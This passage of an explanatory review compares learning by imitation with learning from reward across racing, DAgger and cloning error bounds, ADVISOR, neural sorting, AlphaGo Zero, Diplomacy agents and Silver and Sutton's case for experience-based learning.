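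Gros and colleagues ran 10,000 races in each of six settings. From the start line, every agent always won on a dry road, but on a wet road the Q-learner won more than 1.5 times as often as the DAgger agent. The Q-learner also had the highest success rate from random starting points, with or without a random starting speed, on both kinds of road. DAgger did better than plain cloning. These were new starts on a familiar map, so they don't measure how the agents would do on another track.

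The Q-learner took the longest routes, averaging more steps per successful race than any other kind of agent. This average excludes failed races, which lowers the figure for agents that crashed on the hard starts. But the drawn routes also show the Q-learner departing furthest from the teacher's route.

When Gros and colleagues tested single decisions from random positions, the clones picked the optimal action more often than the other agents. The Q-learner and the DAgger agent made more fatal choices in this test, after which no driver could avoid a crash, but they crashed less in actual races. Gros and colleagues infer that these two agents avoid the situations in which they would choose badly.

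The fastest drive passes close to walls at high speed, which is safe only for a driver who makes no mistakes. A clone that is almost as good as its teacher follows the same line less precisely. Its training gives a fatal mistake no more weight than a harmless one, whereas training from reward gives the fatal one more. Suppose one route takes 20 steps along a wall and another takes 25 steps with more room. A win is worth 82.6 on the first route and 78.6 on the second, and a crash at the end of the first is worth −41.3. The longer route is better once the crash risk on the shorter one exceeds about 3%.

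An agent that practises on a wet road experiences this risk through its rewards. The Q-learner also won more often on dry roads, which is harder to explain because the Q-learning update is calculated as if the agent will choose the best action next, and so leaves out its future mistakes. One possibility, which Gros and colleagues did not test, is that the network gives similar estimates to neighbouring situations, so crashes near a wall lower its estimate for driving anywhere near that wall.

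The comparison was not entirely fair. The imitators learned from 100,000 labelled situations, or twice that for DAgger with its first data set, while the Q-learner could play 100,000 whole races, which would be two million steps at 20 steps per race. But Gros and colleagues picked the best of 120 saved networks for neural cloning and for DAgger, and the best of only eight for the Q-learner. The results are good evidence that an imperfect imitator does badly by copying the fastest route, but only weak evidence about which method needs less experience.

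### How small mistakes add up

Even rare mistakes in copying a teacher can do a lot of damage. On a task of T = 100 steps, a clone might err once in 1,000 decisions in the situations its teacher visits (an error rate of ε = 0.001). It starts where the teacher would, but its first mistake takes it slightly off the teacher's path, where it has seen few or no examples, so it is more likely to err again. A second mistake takes it further away. In the worst case it never gets back, and every later action is wrong too.

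A mistake at step 1 then leads to 100 wrong actions, a mistake at step 2 to 99, and so on. Multiplying each of these counts by its probability, about 0.001, and adding the results gives an average of roughly five wrong actions per attempt. About 90% of attempts contain no mistakes, while the rest contain about 51 wrong actions on average.

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) shows that if each step costs at most 1, the clone's expected total cost exceeds the teacher's by at most εT², which here is 0.001 × 100² = 10. A learner that recovered from every mistake immediately would have an expected excess of only εT, or 0.1. Doubling the task's length raises these figures to 40 and 0.2.

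In full, the second bound is uεT, where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the teacher takes over right afterwards. The smaller figure assumes that u is small, as it is for a driver who drifts towards the edge of a wide road and can steer back. If one mistake ruins the rest of the task, u can be as large as T, and the bound is 10 again. The smaller figure also assumes a low ε, which in this bound is the learner's error rate in the situations its own actions lead to. Plain cloning neither measures nor reduces that rate.

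### Letting the teacher correct the learner's own attempts

Ross and colleagues designed DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, to train the learner in the situations it will actually meet. It works as follows:

1. The teacher performs the task, and a first policy trains on the records.
2. The policy performs the task itself, mistakes included.
3. The teacher names the action it would have taken in each situation the policy reached.
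4. A new policy trains on these answers together with all the earlier ones.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat, and the best policy on validation runs is the result.

The teacher may also keep control part of the time in early rounds, so that a bad first policy does not fill the data with useless situations. The monitored trials in the counting study by Fang and colleagues worked similarly.

Ross and colleagues proved that if some policy of the chosen type can fit all the collected answers well, then after a number of rounds roughly proportional to T, at least one of the policies makes few errors in the situations it reaches. The proof requires a strongly convex loss, which is bowl-shaped with a single minimum. Neural networks generally don't meet this requirement, so the evidence that the method works for them is experimental.

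In the kart-racing game Super Tux Kart, a person steered around a track floating in space, and a linear controller learned to copy the steering from small images of the screen. The controller kept falling off the track. More laps by the same person did not help, because the laps were all alike and none showed how to get back from the edge. With DAgger, which added about 1,000 labelled images per round, the controller almost never fell after five rounds and never fell after fifteen.

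The clone had a similar problem in Super Mario Bros. Its teacher, a planning program, always jumped well before an obstacle, so the clone had no example of what to do when standing against one, and it often stayed there until time ran out. DAgger reached these situations during training and recorded what the teacher would do in them. Its Mario covered an average of 2,980 units in stages about 4,250 units long, or 3,030 when the teacher kept some control in the early rounds. The methods received equal amounts of data and used the same kind of learner, so these experiments are a good test of how the choice of training situations affects performance.

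DAgger helped less where earlier outputs hardly changed later inputs. In a handwriting task, the program read a word letter by letter and used its last prediction as a clue to the next letter. A wrong prediction made that clue misleading but didn't change the image of the next letter. DAgger raised accuracy from 83.6% to 85.5%.

DAgger also demands more of the teacher, who must recommend actions in whatever situations the learner reaches. It changes where the teacher gives advice but not what the teacher would advise there. On the racetrack, the A* teacher still recommended the fastest line from wherever the car had ended up, which helps explain why DAgger did better than cloning but worse than learning from reward.

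### When cloning can do without corrections

For more than a decade, researchers took the T² bound as a reason to prefer interactive methods. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that cloning need not suffer this growth if it minimises the logarithmic loss, the standard cloning loss. For a teacher who always acts the same way in the same situation, they proved that with probability at least 1 − δ

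teacher's reward − clone's reward ≤ 8R · log(2|Π| / δ) / n

Here R is the largest total reward an attempt can earn, n is the number of demonstrations, and |Π| is the number of policies the learner can choose from. The length of the task does not appear in the bound. With a million candidate policies and δ = 1%, about 1,530 demonstrations guarantee a loss of at most a tenth of R, whether each demonstration has ten steps or ten thousand.

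The proof treats each attempt as a whole. The clone and teacher pass through the same situations until they first disagree, so the clone can lose reward only in attempts that contain a disagreement, and at most R in each. Foster and colleagues showed that training on n full demonstrations limits the chance of any disagreement in an attempt, however long the task is. The older bound holds the error rate per step fixed as the task gets longer. The new bound instead fixes the number of demonstrations, which get longer with the task and so each provide more evidence about the teacher.

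The result has conditions:

- **The learner can represent the teacher.** If no available policy matches the teacher, the remaining error can again grow with the length of the task.
- **The policy uses the same weights at every step.** A separate policy for each step has more to learn as the task gets longer, which brings back a factor of T.
- **Total reward stays bounded.** If every step can earn a reward, R grows with T, and so does the possible loss, though still in proportion to T instead of T².
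- **The teacher is consistent.** With a teacher who acts partly at random, halving the error can take four times as many demonstrations, and with rewards at every step the number needed can grow with T² again.

Modern networks usually meet the condition on weights, but the linear controller in the kart game could hardly represent a human driver's behavior, so its falls don't contradict the theorem.

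Foster and colleagues tested the theory with learners that had the same network design as their teachers, so the first condition held. In a simulated walking task and an Atari game, longer tasks did not increase the clone's loss when total reward stayed on the same scale. The loss did grow with task length when the task was to close brackets in the right order. Longer strings need a more complicated policy, so the teacher became harder to learn.

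The theorem also requires the clone to match the teacher's actions exactly most of the time, which is possible with buttons or words but not with steering angles. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that with continuous actions the error can grow exponentially with the number of steps, even in a stable system, where disturbances fade on their own. The proof uses two possible worlds that can't be distinguished from the demonstrations. Each world has its own teacher, whose reactions keep that world steady but would destabilise the other. A smooth, deterministic clone that copies the demonstrations well will therefore amplify its own errors in at least one of them. In the paper's simulation of a system built to be hard, sending no commands eventually led to smaller errors than any learned policy.

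Their result allows for cloning to work if the demonstrations cover a wide enough range of situations, or if the policy is more complex. One such policy outputs several actions at a time and carries them out without taking new observations in between, which gives a stable system time to settle. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) analyses both remedies. Pfeifer, Pronovost and colleagues (2026), in *Difference-Aware Retrieval Policies for Imitation Learning*, instead let the policy look up the most similar recorded situations while it acts and adjust the teacher's actions for the differences. They report gains of 15–46% over standard cloning, mostly on simulated robots, with no further input from the teacher.

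### What a learner gains by asking

If a clone that can represent its teacher has little to gain from corrections, interaction should matter most for learners that can't represent theirs. In *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?*, Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026) find that such a learner can instead represent the teacher's value function, which gives the total reward to expect from each action if the teacher takes over afterwards.

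A value function can be much simpler than a policy. If a building has 1,000 rooms, each with two equally good exits, a teacher might pick one exit arbitrarily in each room and always use it. A student copying the teacher has to learn 1,000 choices, while a student learning the value function only has to learn that both exits are always equally good.

Viano and colleagues' algorithm, OVI, never observes any reward. It learns the task one step at a time. The learner follows its current policy until it reaches that step, where the teacher names an action. The algorithm then finds the available value function that most favors the teacher's choices over the learner's, and makes the actions that this function rates highly more likely. After many repetitions, no available value function rates the teacher's choices much above the learner's. The true value function is assumed to be among them, so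 the learner must collect nearly as much reward as the teacher.

Viano and colleagues constructed two-step tasks in which any learner limited to recorded demonstrations needs a number of them proportional to the number of situations, even though there are only two candidate value functions. If the learner takes a different but equally good exit, it arrives in a room the teacher never entered. The records don't show what to do there, but an interactive learner can ask the teacher.

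Another experiment compared a simplified version of OVI with cloning and DAgger on four standard control tasks. The teachers were networks with 64 units per layer, and the learners had between 2 and 64. Each method got ten demonstrations or ten rounds of questions, and results were averaged over 50 runs. Cloning and DAgger did well at full size but got worse as the learner shrank, while OVI had the best average return at every size. In a separate artificial task, OVI soon earned nearly as much reward as the teacher, but it didn't come to behave more like the teacher during training. DAgger did, but it was slower to earn the reward. So a learner can depend on a teacher's answers throughout training and still solve the task in its own way.

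### A teacher who knows what is behind the doors

The learners so far had the information they needed to choose well. On the racetrack, their inputs included position and velocity, which determine the best action on a fixed map. Copying fails in a different way when the teacher's choice depends on something the learner can't observe.

A learner must choose one of four doors. One is a safe door that always gives a reward of +1. Of the other three, one gives +2 and two give −2, and the +2 moves at random among them between attempts. The teacher knows where the +2 is and always opens that door, but the four doors look identical to the learner.

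In the demonstrations, the teacher opens each of the three risky doors a third of the time and never opens the safe one. The clone learns to match these frequencies, so it picks a risky door at random and earns an average reward of (2 − 2 − 2)/3 = −0.67. An agent trained by reward learns to take the safe door, because that door gives a reward of 1 while the risky doors average −0.67.

More demonstrations would only bring the clone's probabilities closer to one third each. DAgger doesn't help either, because the learner already visits the same states as the teacher, and the teacher's answer still depends on where the prize is hidden. A teacher who didn't know where the prize was would be better, because it would choose the safe door and its clone would earn 1.

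The example simplifies a task from Weihs, Jain and colleagues' *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* (2020). They use "imitation gap" to mean the difference between the teacher's policy and the policy a less informed learner gets by copying it. They proved that a learner that fits the teacher perfectly responds to each observation with the average of the teacher's policies across all the situations that produce that observation.

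This averaging can also make a learner wander. In another of their examples, the goal is at one end of a corridor, and only the teacher knows which end. Suppose each end is ten cells away and the learner sees only one cell ahead. The teacher goes left in half the demonstrations and right in the other half, so the clone chooses left or right with equal probability at every step until it sees an end. It takes 81 steps on average to see an end, and about 91 in total to reach the goal. A learner that walked straight towards one end, and turned back if the goal wasn't there, would need 19 on average.

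Weihs and colleagues tested a two-dimensional version in which the goal was in a random corner of a square. They ran training 25 times for each pairing of teacher and learner. Learners that copied the teacher generally came close to the best possible result when both could see equally far. They did much worse when the teacher could see even slightly further, though the largest differences in sight did not always give the worst results.

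### Deciding when to stop copying

A common remedy is to copy first and switch to reward later. At the doors this can be worse than not copying at all, because the clone has learned never to try the safe door. Weihs and colleagues' method, ADVISOR, adjusts how much the learner copies in each situation. It trains a second policy, the auxiliary, only to predict the teacher from what the learner can see. The learner mostly copies where the auxiliary predicts the teacher well, and mostly follows reward where it predicts badly.

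The loss in each situation is a weighted sum:

w · (copying loss) + (1 − w) · (reward loss), with w = e^(−αd)

The distance d measures how far the auxiliary's probabilities are from the teacher's, and α determines how quickly w falls as d grows. For a teacher that always picks one action, w equals p^α, where p is the probability the auxiliary gives that action. The smallest α that Weihs and colleagues tried was 4. At that value, if a trained auxiliary gives each risky door a probability of 1/3, w is (1/3)⁴, or about 0.01, so the agent learns almost entirely from reward. Where the auxiliary gives the teacher's action a probability of 0.99, w is 0.96.

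Their actual door task requires both copying and learning from reward. The safe door has a lock with a ten-symbol code that stays the same in every attempt. Each symbol has three options, so there are 59,049 possible codes, and a wrong one earns 0. The agent trained on reward alone scored 0, which is what an agent gets if it has learned to avoid the risky doors but can't open the lock. The agent trained only by copying scored −0.59, close to the −0.67 expected from guessing. ADVISOR scored 1. The teacher could be asked for an action in any situation, so ADVISOR probably learned from reward to choose the locked door and then learned the unchanging code by copying the teacher.

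ADVISOR also did well in mazes where the learner started in the dark and had to switch on a light. The teacher could navigate without light and never touched the switch, so its demonstrations didn't show that the switch was useful. In the version with deadly lava and a light that stays on, every method without ADVISOR scored 0.

| Training | Locked-door task, reward | Dark lava maze, reward | Going to a given point, success | Finding an object, success |
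|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward alone | 0 | 0 | 79.0% | 31.6% |
| Copying alone | −0.59 | 0 | 76.7% | 13.6% |
| Copying and reward combined | −0.17 | 0 | 78.2% | 19.8% |
| ADVISOR | 1 | 0.80 | 88.2% | 29.9% |

For the door and maze tasks, Weihs and colleagues gave all 15 training methods the same network and trained each with 50 random settings. They report the score a user could expect from the best of ten such settings. This comparison is more careful than most, but the tasks suit ADVISOR, and Weihs and colleagues acknowledge designing some of them to study the imitation gap.

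The last two columns come from standard navigation tasks in realistic 3D interiors, where the teacher knew the shortest path and the learner saw only camera images and a description of its goal. In the task of going to a given point, the agents were tested in homes they hadn't seen before, so ADVISOR's lead there is also evidence that it generalises better. ADVISOR also learned faster. After a tenth of the training, it succeeded 67.3% of the time, compared with 54.7% for reward alone and 35.5% for copying alone.

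In the object-search task, agents trained with reward alone succeeded slightly more often than agents trained with ADVISOR, but the ADVISOR agents scored slightly higher when shorter paths counted for more. Agents trained only to copy the teacher did worst on both measures. A teacher that already knows where the object is walks straight to it and never demonstrates how to search.

The auxiliary measures only whether the teacher is predictable, so ADVISOR cannot distinguish a teacher with hidden knowledge from one that acts at random. In one lava maze, the teacher gave random advice whenever the learner came near the goal. Copying alone scored 0.02, while ADVISOR scored 0.94 because it stopped copying near the goal. The same rule would make ADVISOR ignore a good teacher who varies between two equally good routes, so it would have to learn a route from reward there.

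## Whether learners keep the teacher's method in sorting, Go and Diplomacy

On the racetrack, the agent that drove least like the A* teacher won the most races. But it had never trained on the teacher's drives, so it can't show what happens when an agent learns a good method and could still improve on it. Sorting a list is a convenient test of that because we know how many steps the standard methods take, anyone can check the result, and counting the learner's steps shows whether it has improved on its teacher's method or only departed from it.

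### Sorting with and without a teacher

Li, Gimeno and colleagues (2020), in *Strong Generalization and Efficiency in Neural Programs*, trained small networks to sort lists of numbers. The network controls four pointers, each marking a place in the list. At every step it receives 68 yes-or-no facts about them, such as whether one pointer marks a larger element than another, but not the numbers themselves. It then picks one of 28 instructions, which swap a marked element with the next one, move a pointer by one place, or move a pointer to another pointer's position. The network has no memory, so it has to store anything it needs to keep track of in the pointers' positions.

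The teacher for these instructions was insertion sort, which takes the elements one by one and moves each to the left until it meets one that is no larger. Doubling the list roughly quadruples the work. A larger set of 2,096 instructions also let the network swap any two marked elements and call functions, which can restart the procedure on part of the list. With these additions, the network could run quicksort, the other teacher, which picks one element, moves smaller elements in front of it and larger ones behind it, and then does the same within each part. Doubling the list slightly more than doubles quicksort's work.

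As in the counting studies, whether the agent could extrapolate depended on its design, in this case its narrow view of the list. In an earlier attempt, Li and colleagues gave a different network the comparisons between all pairs of elements and trained it to copy a simple teacher on lists of 10 to 20 elements. It sorted every test list of 10 or 20 elements, a third of those with 30, and none with 40. A clone that used the four pointers sorted all its test lists, which had up to 1,000 elements.

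Clones reproduced their teachers almost perfectly after brief training, so they needed the same number of steps. To reduce that number, Li and colleagues trained networks from random weights with a penalty for every step until the list was in order. In one version, the networks were also trained to copy the instruction the teacher would have used in each situation they reached, as in DAgger. The copying term had a weight of only 0.001, so the networks could still choose different instructions.

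The other version had no teacher, and the step penalty alone was not enough to train it. Training attempts on lists of up to 20 elements ended after at most 400 steps, so every failed attempt received the same total penalty, which gave the agent nothing to learn from. A shuffled list of 20 elements has 95 pairs in the wrong order on average, and swapping two neighbours corrects at most one of them, so an untrained agent would have to make about 95 useful swaps within 400 steps before its score changed. Li and colleagues therefore added a shaped reward, which was positive for each additional pair of neighbours in the right order and negative for each pair the agent put out of order.

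All the agents in the table sorted every test list, and the figures are average numbers of steps. The agents with quicksort's instructions trained on lists of 30 to 50 elements.

| Method | 20 elements | 50 elements | 1,000 elements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion sort (teacher) | 209 | 1,276 | 501,052 |
| Reward with insertion sort as teacher | 191 | 1,229 | 500,057 |
| Reward from scratch, same instructions | 252 | 1,764 | 748,785 |
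| Quicksort (teacher) | 242 | 789 | 27,634 |
| Reward with quicksort as teacher | 224 | 728 | 25,635 |
| Reward from scratch, same instructions | 221 | 1,316 | 502,036 |

The agent taught by quicksort still needed fewer steps than quicksort on lists of 100,000 elements, taking 4,227,102 against 4,602,545, or 8% fewer. It didn't save time, because every step requires running the network, and testing 100 lists of that length took three days.

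Li and colleagues say only that the learned methods differ qualitatively from the teachers', and provide videos of them. The step counts allow a rough guess at what changed, though different methods can have similar counts. Any method that sorts by swapping neighbours needs 249,750 swaps on average for a shuffled list of 1,000 elements. Insertion sort and the agent that learned from it both take about two instructions per necessary swap, but the agent saves roughly one instruction per element (47 on lists of 50, and 995 on lists of 1,000). That looks like the teacher's method with some of the bookkeeping removed. The agent trained from scratch takes about three instructions per swap. This is close to the count for bubble sort, a slower method that sweeps through the list repeatedly and needs 750,519 steps on lists of 1,000, although nobody had shown the agent that method.

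The agent trained from scratch had all the instructions it needed to discover quicksort, but its work still quadrupled when the list doubled in length. The lack of a teacher may not be the only reason. Li and colleagues found that the shaped reward helped agents learn to sort much sooner but also made them more likely to get stuck with an inefficient method, and none of the agents that outperformed quicksort had trained with it. Quicksort's early moves carry elements a long way and may leave few neighbours in order, so the shaped reward probably favours methods that put nearby elements in order first. The twentyfold gap on lists of 1,000 therefore reflects a difference in reward as well as in teaching. The figures also come from the best agents in a search over training settings, so they show what each training method can achieve rather than what it usually does.

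Leaving the teacher's method can also make an agent generalise worse. In another task, the agent had to find an item in an ordered list, and its teacher was binary search, which halves the remaining list at each look. On lists of 20, binary search took 6.3 steps, the agent trained with reward and a teacher took 4.1, and the agent trained from scratch took 4.3. On lists of 1,000, binary search took 21.8 steps, the taught agent took 85.8, and the untaught agent took 168.6. Training had rewarded both agents for shortcuts that work on short lists, and the taught agent had lost the part of binary search that helps on long ones, which an exact copy of the teacher would have kept.

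In the knapsack problem, where the agent chooses items of the greatest total value within a weight limit, an agent trained from scratch found better selections than one with a teacher. The teacher tried out combinations in a fixed order. The agent received a reward each time it improved on its best selection so far, so it did not have to wait for a rare success. With 20 items and 400 steps, the agent trained from scratch found selections worth 6.51 on average, against 6.43 for the teacher after 2,000 steps.

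### Go from human games and from random play

Nobody knows the best way to play Go, a board game in which two players place stones to surround territory, but many expert games are on record. In DeepMind's AlphaGo, one network first learned from such records to predict expert moves, then improved by policy-gradient training against itself. Another network learned from games of self-play to predict the winner. During a match, a tree search used both networks to explore likely continuations, mainly the promising ones. AlphaGo beat the European champion Fan Hui in October 2015, and a stronger version beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, by four games to one in March 2016.

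AlphaGo Zero, which Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2017) presented in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, started from random play and used no human games. It knew the rules and could simulate the game perfectly. A single network gives each move a a probability p(a) and estimates the outcome of the game, v. Before each move in training, a search runs 1,600 simulations and turns the number of visits to each move into new, usually better probabilities π(a). Apart from a small penalty on large weights, the network then trains to minimise

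(z − v)² − Σₐ π(a) log p(a)

where z is 1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 if not. The sum is the loss of behavioural cloning, with the search in the teacher's place. If the network gave a move 10% and the search spent 70% of its visits there, training pushes the network towards 70%, and the next search starts from better guesses. So AlphaGo Zero also learns by imitation, but from a teacher that improves along with it. The reward comes in through v, which guides the search towards positions that tend to win.

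After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, AlphaGo Zero won all 100 games against the version that had defeated Lee Sedol. That result is weak evidence of the value of human games, because the new program also had a better network. Silver and colleagues tested two changes to the network's design on a fixed set of games, and each added about 600 points on the Elo scale, where a lead of 200 points means a 75% chance of winning.

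For a closer comparison, Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design on human games from KGS, an online Go server. The human-trained network predicted 54.3% of the moves in a separate collection of professional games, while AlphaGo Zero's network predicted 49.0% after three days of training. The human-trained player was also stronger at first, but AlphaGo Zero overtook it within 24 hours, or after about 1.6 million games if self-play ran at a steady pace. Their table shows that AlphaGo Zero was better at predicting who would win professional games, with an error of 0.177 against 0.207, although their text says the human-trained network was better.

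A network can be better at predicting human moves and worse at choosing good ones because cloning trains it to copy mistakes as much as brilliant moves, and the KGS games were played by amateurs. The human-trained network had no further training from reward, so the test compares copying with learning from reward. It doesn't show whether human games are a good starting point for learning from reward.

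AlphaGo Master used the same learning algorithm and network design as AlphaGo Zero but started from human games, and it beat top professionals 60–0 online. A larger version of AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days on 29 million games, won 89 of 100 games against it. Master also used hand-made descriptions of the board and an older way of evaluating positions, so starting from human games may not explain its loss. The match does show that a program can reach that level without human games. Axios quoted the computer scientist Satinder Singh in *New AlphaGo AI learns without help from humans* (2017); he took the result as evidence that reinforcement learning can do much better than systems that rely on human expertise.

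AlphaGo Zero discovered some of the standard human sequences for the corners of the Go board, called joseki, by itself. Silver and colleagues tracked five that professionals commonly use, including the small avalanche and the knight's move pincer, and all five appeared during training. After 10 hours, the corner sequence the program played most often was a weak one. After 47 hours it was the 3-3 invasion, which professionals also play, and later it was a variation that had been unknown to human players. Beginners learn early about ladders, chains of captures that can run across the whole board, but AlphaGo Zero learned them only late in training.

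An agent that plays like people may therefore not have learned from them. Some human openings are good enough that self-play finds them too. AlphaGo Zero's larger network predicted 51.3% of professional moves after 40 days of training, slightly more than the smaller network had after three days, so more training did not simply take the program further from human play.

### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

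*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) introduced AlphaZero, a general version of the program that learned chess and shogi as well as Go from self-play. If such a program finds good ideas that people have missed, people might be able to learn them from its games.

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, tried to teach AlphaZero's chess ideas to four top grandmasters. They looked for patterns in AlphaZero's internal activity that went with particular plans. They kept a pattern only if it was new, meaning it contained information present in AlphaZero's games but missing from human ones, and teachable, meaning it helped another program that had not yet learned the idea. They then turned the remaining patterns into chess puzzles.

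In one position, most players would capture a pawn or piece with the rook and continue the attack on the king's side. AlphaZero instead retreats its queen to the first rank to regroup on the other side of the board, and in its analysis no other plan keeps the advantage. Four grandmasters first solved puzzles unaided, then studied AlphaZero's moves in examples of each idea. Afterwards, all four were better at finding AlphaZero's choices.

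Here people learned from the program's demonstrations. Only four players took part, and agreeing with AlphaZero more often in selected puzzles does not show that they would win more games. Still, the result makes it less likely that AlphaZero's unfamiliar moves depend entirely on calculation that no person could follow. Schut and colleagues suspect that human players have fixed expectations about which ideas matter in a given position, and that AlphaZero combines ideas more freely because it learned without those expectations.

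### Why Diplomacy agents need human habits

In Go and chess, a good strategy works whatever the opponent is used to, but in Diplomacy it may not, because players need each other's help. Seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe, and whoever controls 18 wins. In the "no-press" version they can't talk. All players write their orders at the same time, and a unit can support another player's attack only if its order names the exact attack that player has chosen.

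Two allies might do equally well attacking from the north or the south, as long as they both choose the same side. Groups of players settle such choices by habit. If a game had ten such choices, each with two options, two groups that had formed their habits independently would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of agreeing on all ten.

Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, trained an agent called DORA by self-play, without human games or shaped reward. They first tested it on a two-player version, where neither player can gain from cooperating. DORA averaged 87% against top human players over 26 games, or 78% after a correction for luck.

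In the seven-player game, each player's score was the square of its number of supply centres divided by the sum of all seven players' squares, so equally good players average one seventh, or 14.3%. A single DORA playing against six copies of SearchBot, a strong earlier agent based on human games, scored 11.0%, while a single SearchBot against six DORAs scored 1.1%. DORA was evidently good at the game when the other players were also DORAs. But when the DORAs came from two separate training runs, a single copy of one against six of the other also scored badly, with 7.5% in one pairing and 3.2% in the reverse. A lack of skill is a hard way to explain this, because the two had learned in the same way.

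Bakhtin and colleagues trained a Diplomacy agent on human games and then improved it by self-play, and it scored 36.3% against six SearchBots. To get this result, they took the candidate moves in training from a fixed network that had learned from people, and they stopped training early. Without such measures, self-play drifts away from human habits even when it starts with them.

In *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) dealt with this drift directly. They first trained a clone on human games, and then penalised players in self-play for straying from it. A player with policy π tries to maximise

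expected score − λ · D(π, τ)

where τ is the clone's policy, D measures how far π is from it (the Kullback–Leibler divergence), and λ sets the strength of the penalty. For fixed expected scores Q, the best compromise gives each action a probability proportional to τ(a) · e^(Q(a)/λ).

Suppose people attack from the north 90% of the time and from the south 10%, and the southern attack has an expected score 0.02 higher. With λ = 0.1, the player attacks from the south 12% of the time. With λ = 0.01 it does so 45% of the time, and with λ = 0.001 almost always. If the two attacks are equally good, it keeps the human 90–10 split at all three values. The penalty therefore preserves human habits most strongly when the options earn equal reward.

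The resulting agents, called Diplodocus, model different players as having different values of λ. They predict that other players will stay fairly close to human habits, but use a very low λ for their own moves after the first turn. This lets them play good moves that people rarely choose while still predicting what other players will do.

Bakhtin and colleagues compared several agents that shared a network design but used human games differently. Each agent played against a mix of other programs, and some of the agents also played in a tournament where one agent faced six people at a time.

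| Agent | Use of human games in training | Score among programs | Score among people |
|---|---|---|---|
| DORA | None | 13% | 13% |
| DNVI | Starting point only | 15% | Not entered |
| DNVI-NPU | Starting point and fixed source of moves | 20% | Not entered |
| BRBot | Learned to beat a clone of human players | 18% | 23% |
| Diplodocus-High | Penalty for straying, stronger version | 28% | 27% |
| Diplodocus-Low | Penalty for straying, weaker for some players | 29% | 26% |

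The tournament had 200 games and 62 human participants. Diplodocus-High ranked first among the 43 players with at least five games, and DORA ranked 32nd. Each agent played only 50 games, so its score has a standard error of three or four points. This is precise enough to distinguish Diplodocus from DORA, but not from BRBot or the best people. The comparison among programs separates the agents more clearly. It also shows that starting an agent from human play achieved little unless training kept it close to human play.

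Diplodocus stayed recognisably human without losing strength. During training, Diplodocus-High's score rose while its network remained good at predicting human moves, whereas DORA and DNVI got worse at predicting them. Three expert players judged the tournament games without knowing which agent was which. All three picked a Diplodocus agent as the strongest and as the one they would most like to cooperate with.

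Other researchers have tried to train cooperative agents without human data. Bakhtin and colleagues say that these methods had some success in simplified settings, but that none had proved competitive with people in large cooperative games. More computation would not solve the problem for self-play from scratch, because the rules of Diplomacy do not determine which of many workable habits people have adopted.

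### Silver and Sutton's case for experience

David Silver, a leading researcher behind AlphaGo and AlphaZero, and Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, think the lesson of Go applies far beyond games. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they argue that imitating people can make a system competent at many things but probably can't make it superhuman at most of the important ones. Their essay continues Sutton's 2019 argument that the biggest advances had come from machines that improve by learning with a lot of computation, rather than from built-in human insight (The Decoder, *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing*).

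Silver and Sutton argue that AI developers have used up most of the human data that could improve a strong agent, or soon will. Those data also can't include theorems and technologies that people have yet to discover or invent. But an agent's own experience gets more useful as the agent improves, because a stronger agent reaches situations that a weaker one never would.

Silver and Sutton also object to rewards based on human judgement. If an expert scores a cake recipe without baking it, an agent can't learn that a recipe the expert dislikes would have tasted good. They prefer "grounded" rewards, which measure what happens after the agent acts, such as whether people enjoyed the cake. Similarly, an agent that copies human reasoning also copies human errors. An agent trained on the thinking of 1,000 years ago might have explained physical events in religious terms, and would have needed to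 interact with the world to find out otherwise.

Their main recent example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people, then generated 100 million more through reinforcement learning, using a proof checker to test its attempts. This is good evidence that practice can take an agent well beyond its examples, but it leaves open whether the agent needed them. The same question remains for the sorting agents that outperformed quicksort, because they also had a teacher.

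Silver and Sutton's proposal leaves a role for people. They remark that experience and human data "are not exact opposites", because a dog learns entirely from experience, but much of that experience is of humans. This partly answers the objection from Diplomacy, since an agent could learn human habits by playing with people and being rewarded when cooperation succeeds. However, it would need a lot of practice. AlphaGo Zero played its first 4.9 million games against itself in three days. Playing that many against people, one at a time and at an hour each, would take about 560 years. An agent can learn the same habits much faster from records of human play.

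The argument also depends on finding suitable rewards. Go has an exact score, and a proof checker accepts or rejects a proof, but a goal such as "improve my fitness" has no such measure. Silver and Sutton suggest a network that combines measurements such as heart rate, sleep and steps into a reward, and adjusts the combination when users say they are dissatisfied. A small amount of human feedback could then direct a large amount of independent learning. They believe that such corrections could often catch a badly chosen reward before it does much harm, but they accept that this is not guaranteed. People would have to notice the problem in time, and Silver and Sutton concede that agents that act alone for long periods give people fewer chances to step in, and that agents that move away from human ways of thinking may be harder to understand.

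In *Entry #3*, the blogger Gerard Sans objects to the essay more fundamentally, criticising its basic assumptions and speculative vocabulary. Sans thinks it passes over serious technical difficulties and encourages people to see human qualities in machines. The criticism of its vocabulary is fair, since "experience" can suggest more than data from an agent's own actions, but AlphaGo Zero's results do not depend on what its training is called. The stronger objection is that Go is an unusually favourable case, with a perfect simulator, an exact reward and no need to cooperate.

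Silver has since left DeepMind to pursue the idea in a new company, Ineffable Intelligence. According to *Learning from Experience* (2026), the company reportedly raised around a billion dollars in its seed round, more than any European start-up had raised at that stage.

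## Following instructions in a 3D playroom

Many everyday requests, like Silver and Sutton's fitness goal, have no exact measure of success. If someone says "put the ball near the box", no formula defines how close the ball must be. In *Imitating Interactive Intelligence*, Abramson, Ahuja and colleagues at DeepMind (2020) trained agents to follow such requests in a simulated room. They argued that the agents should start by copying people, because an untrained agent would learn almost nothing from human judges.

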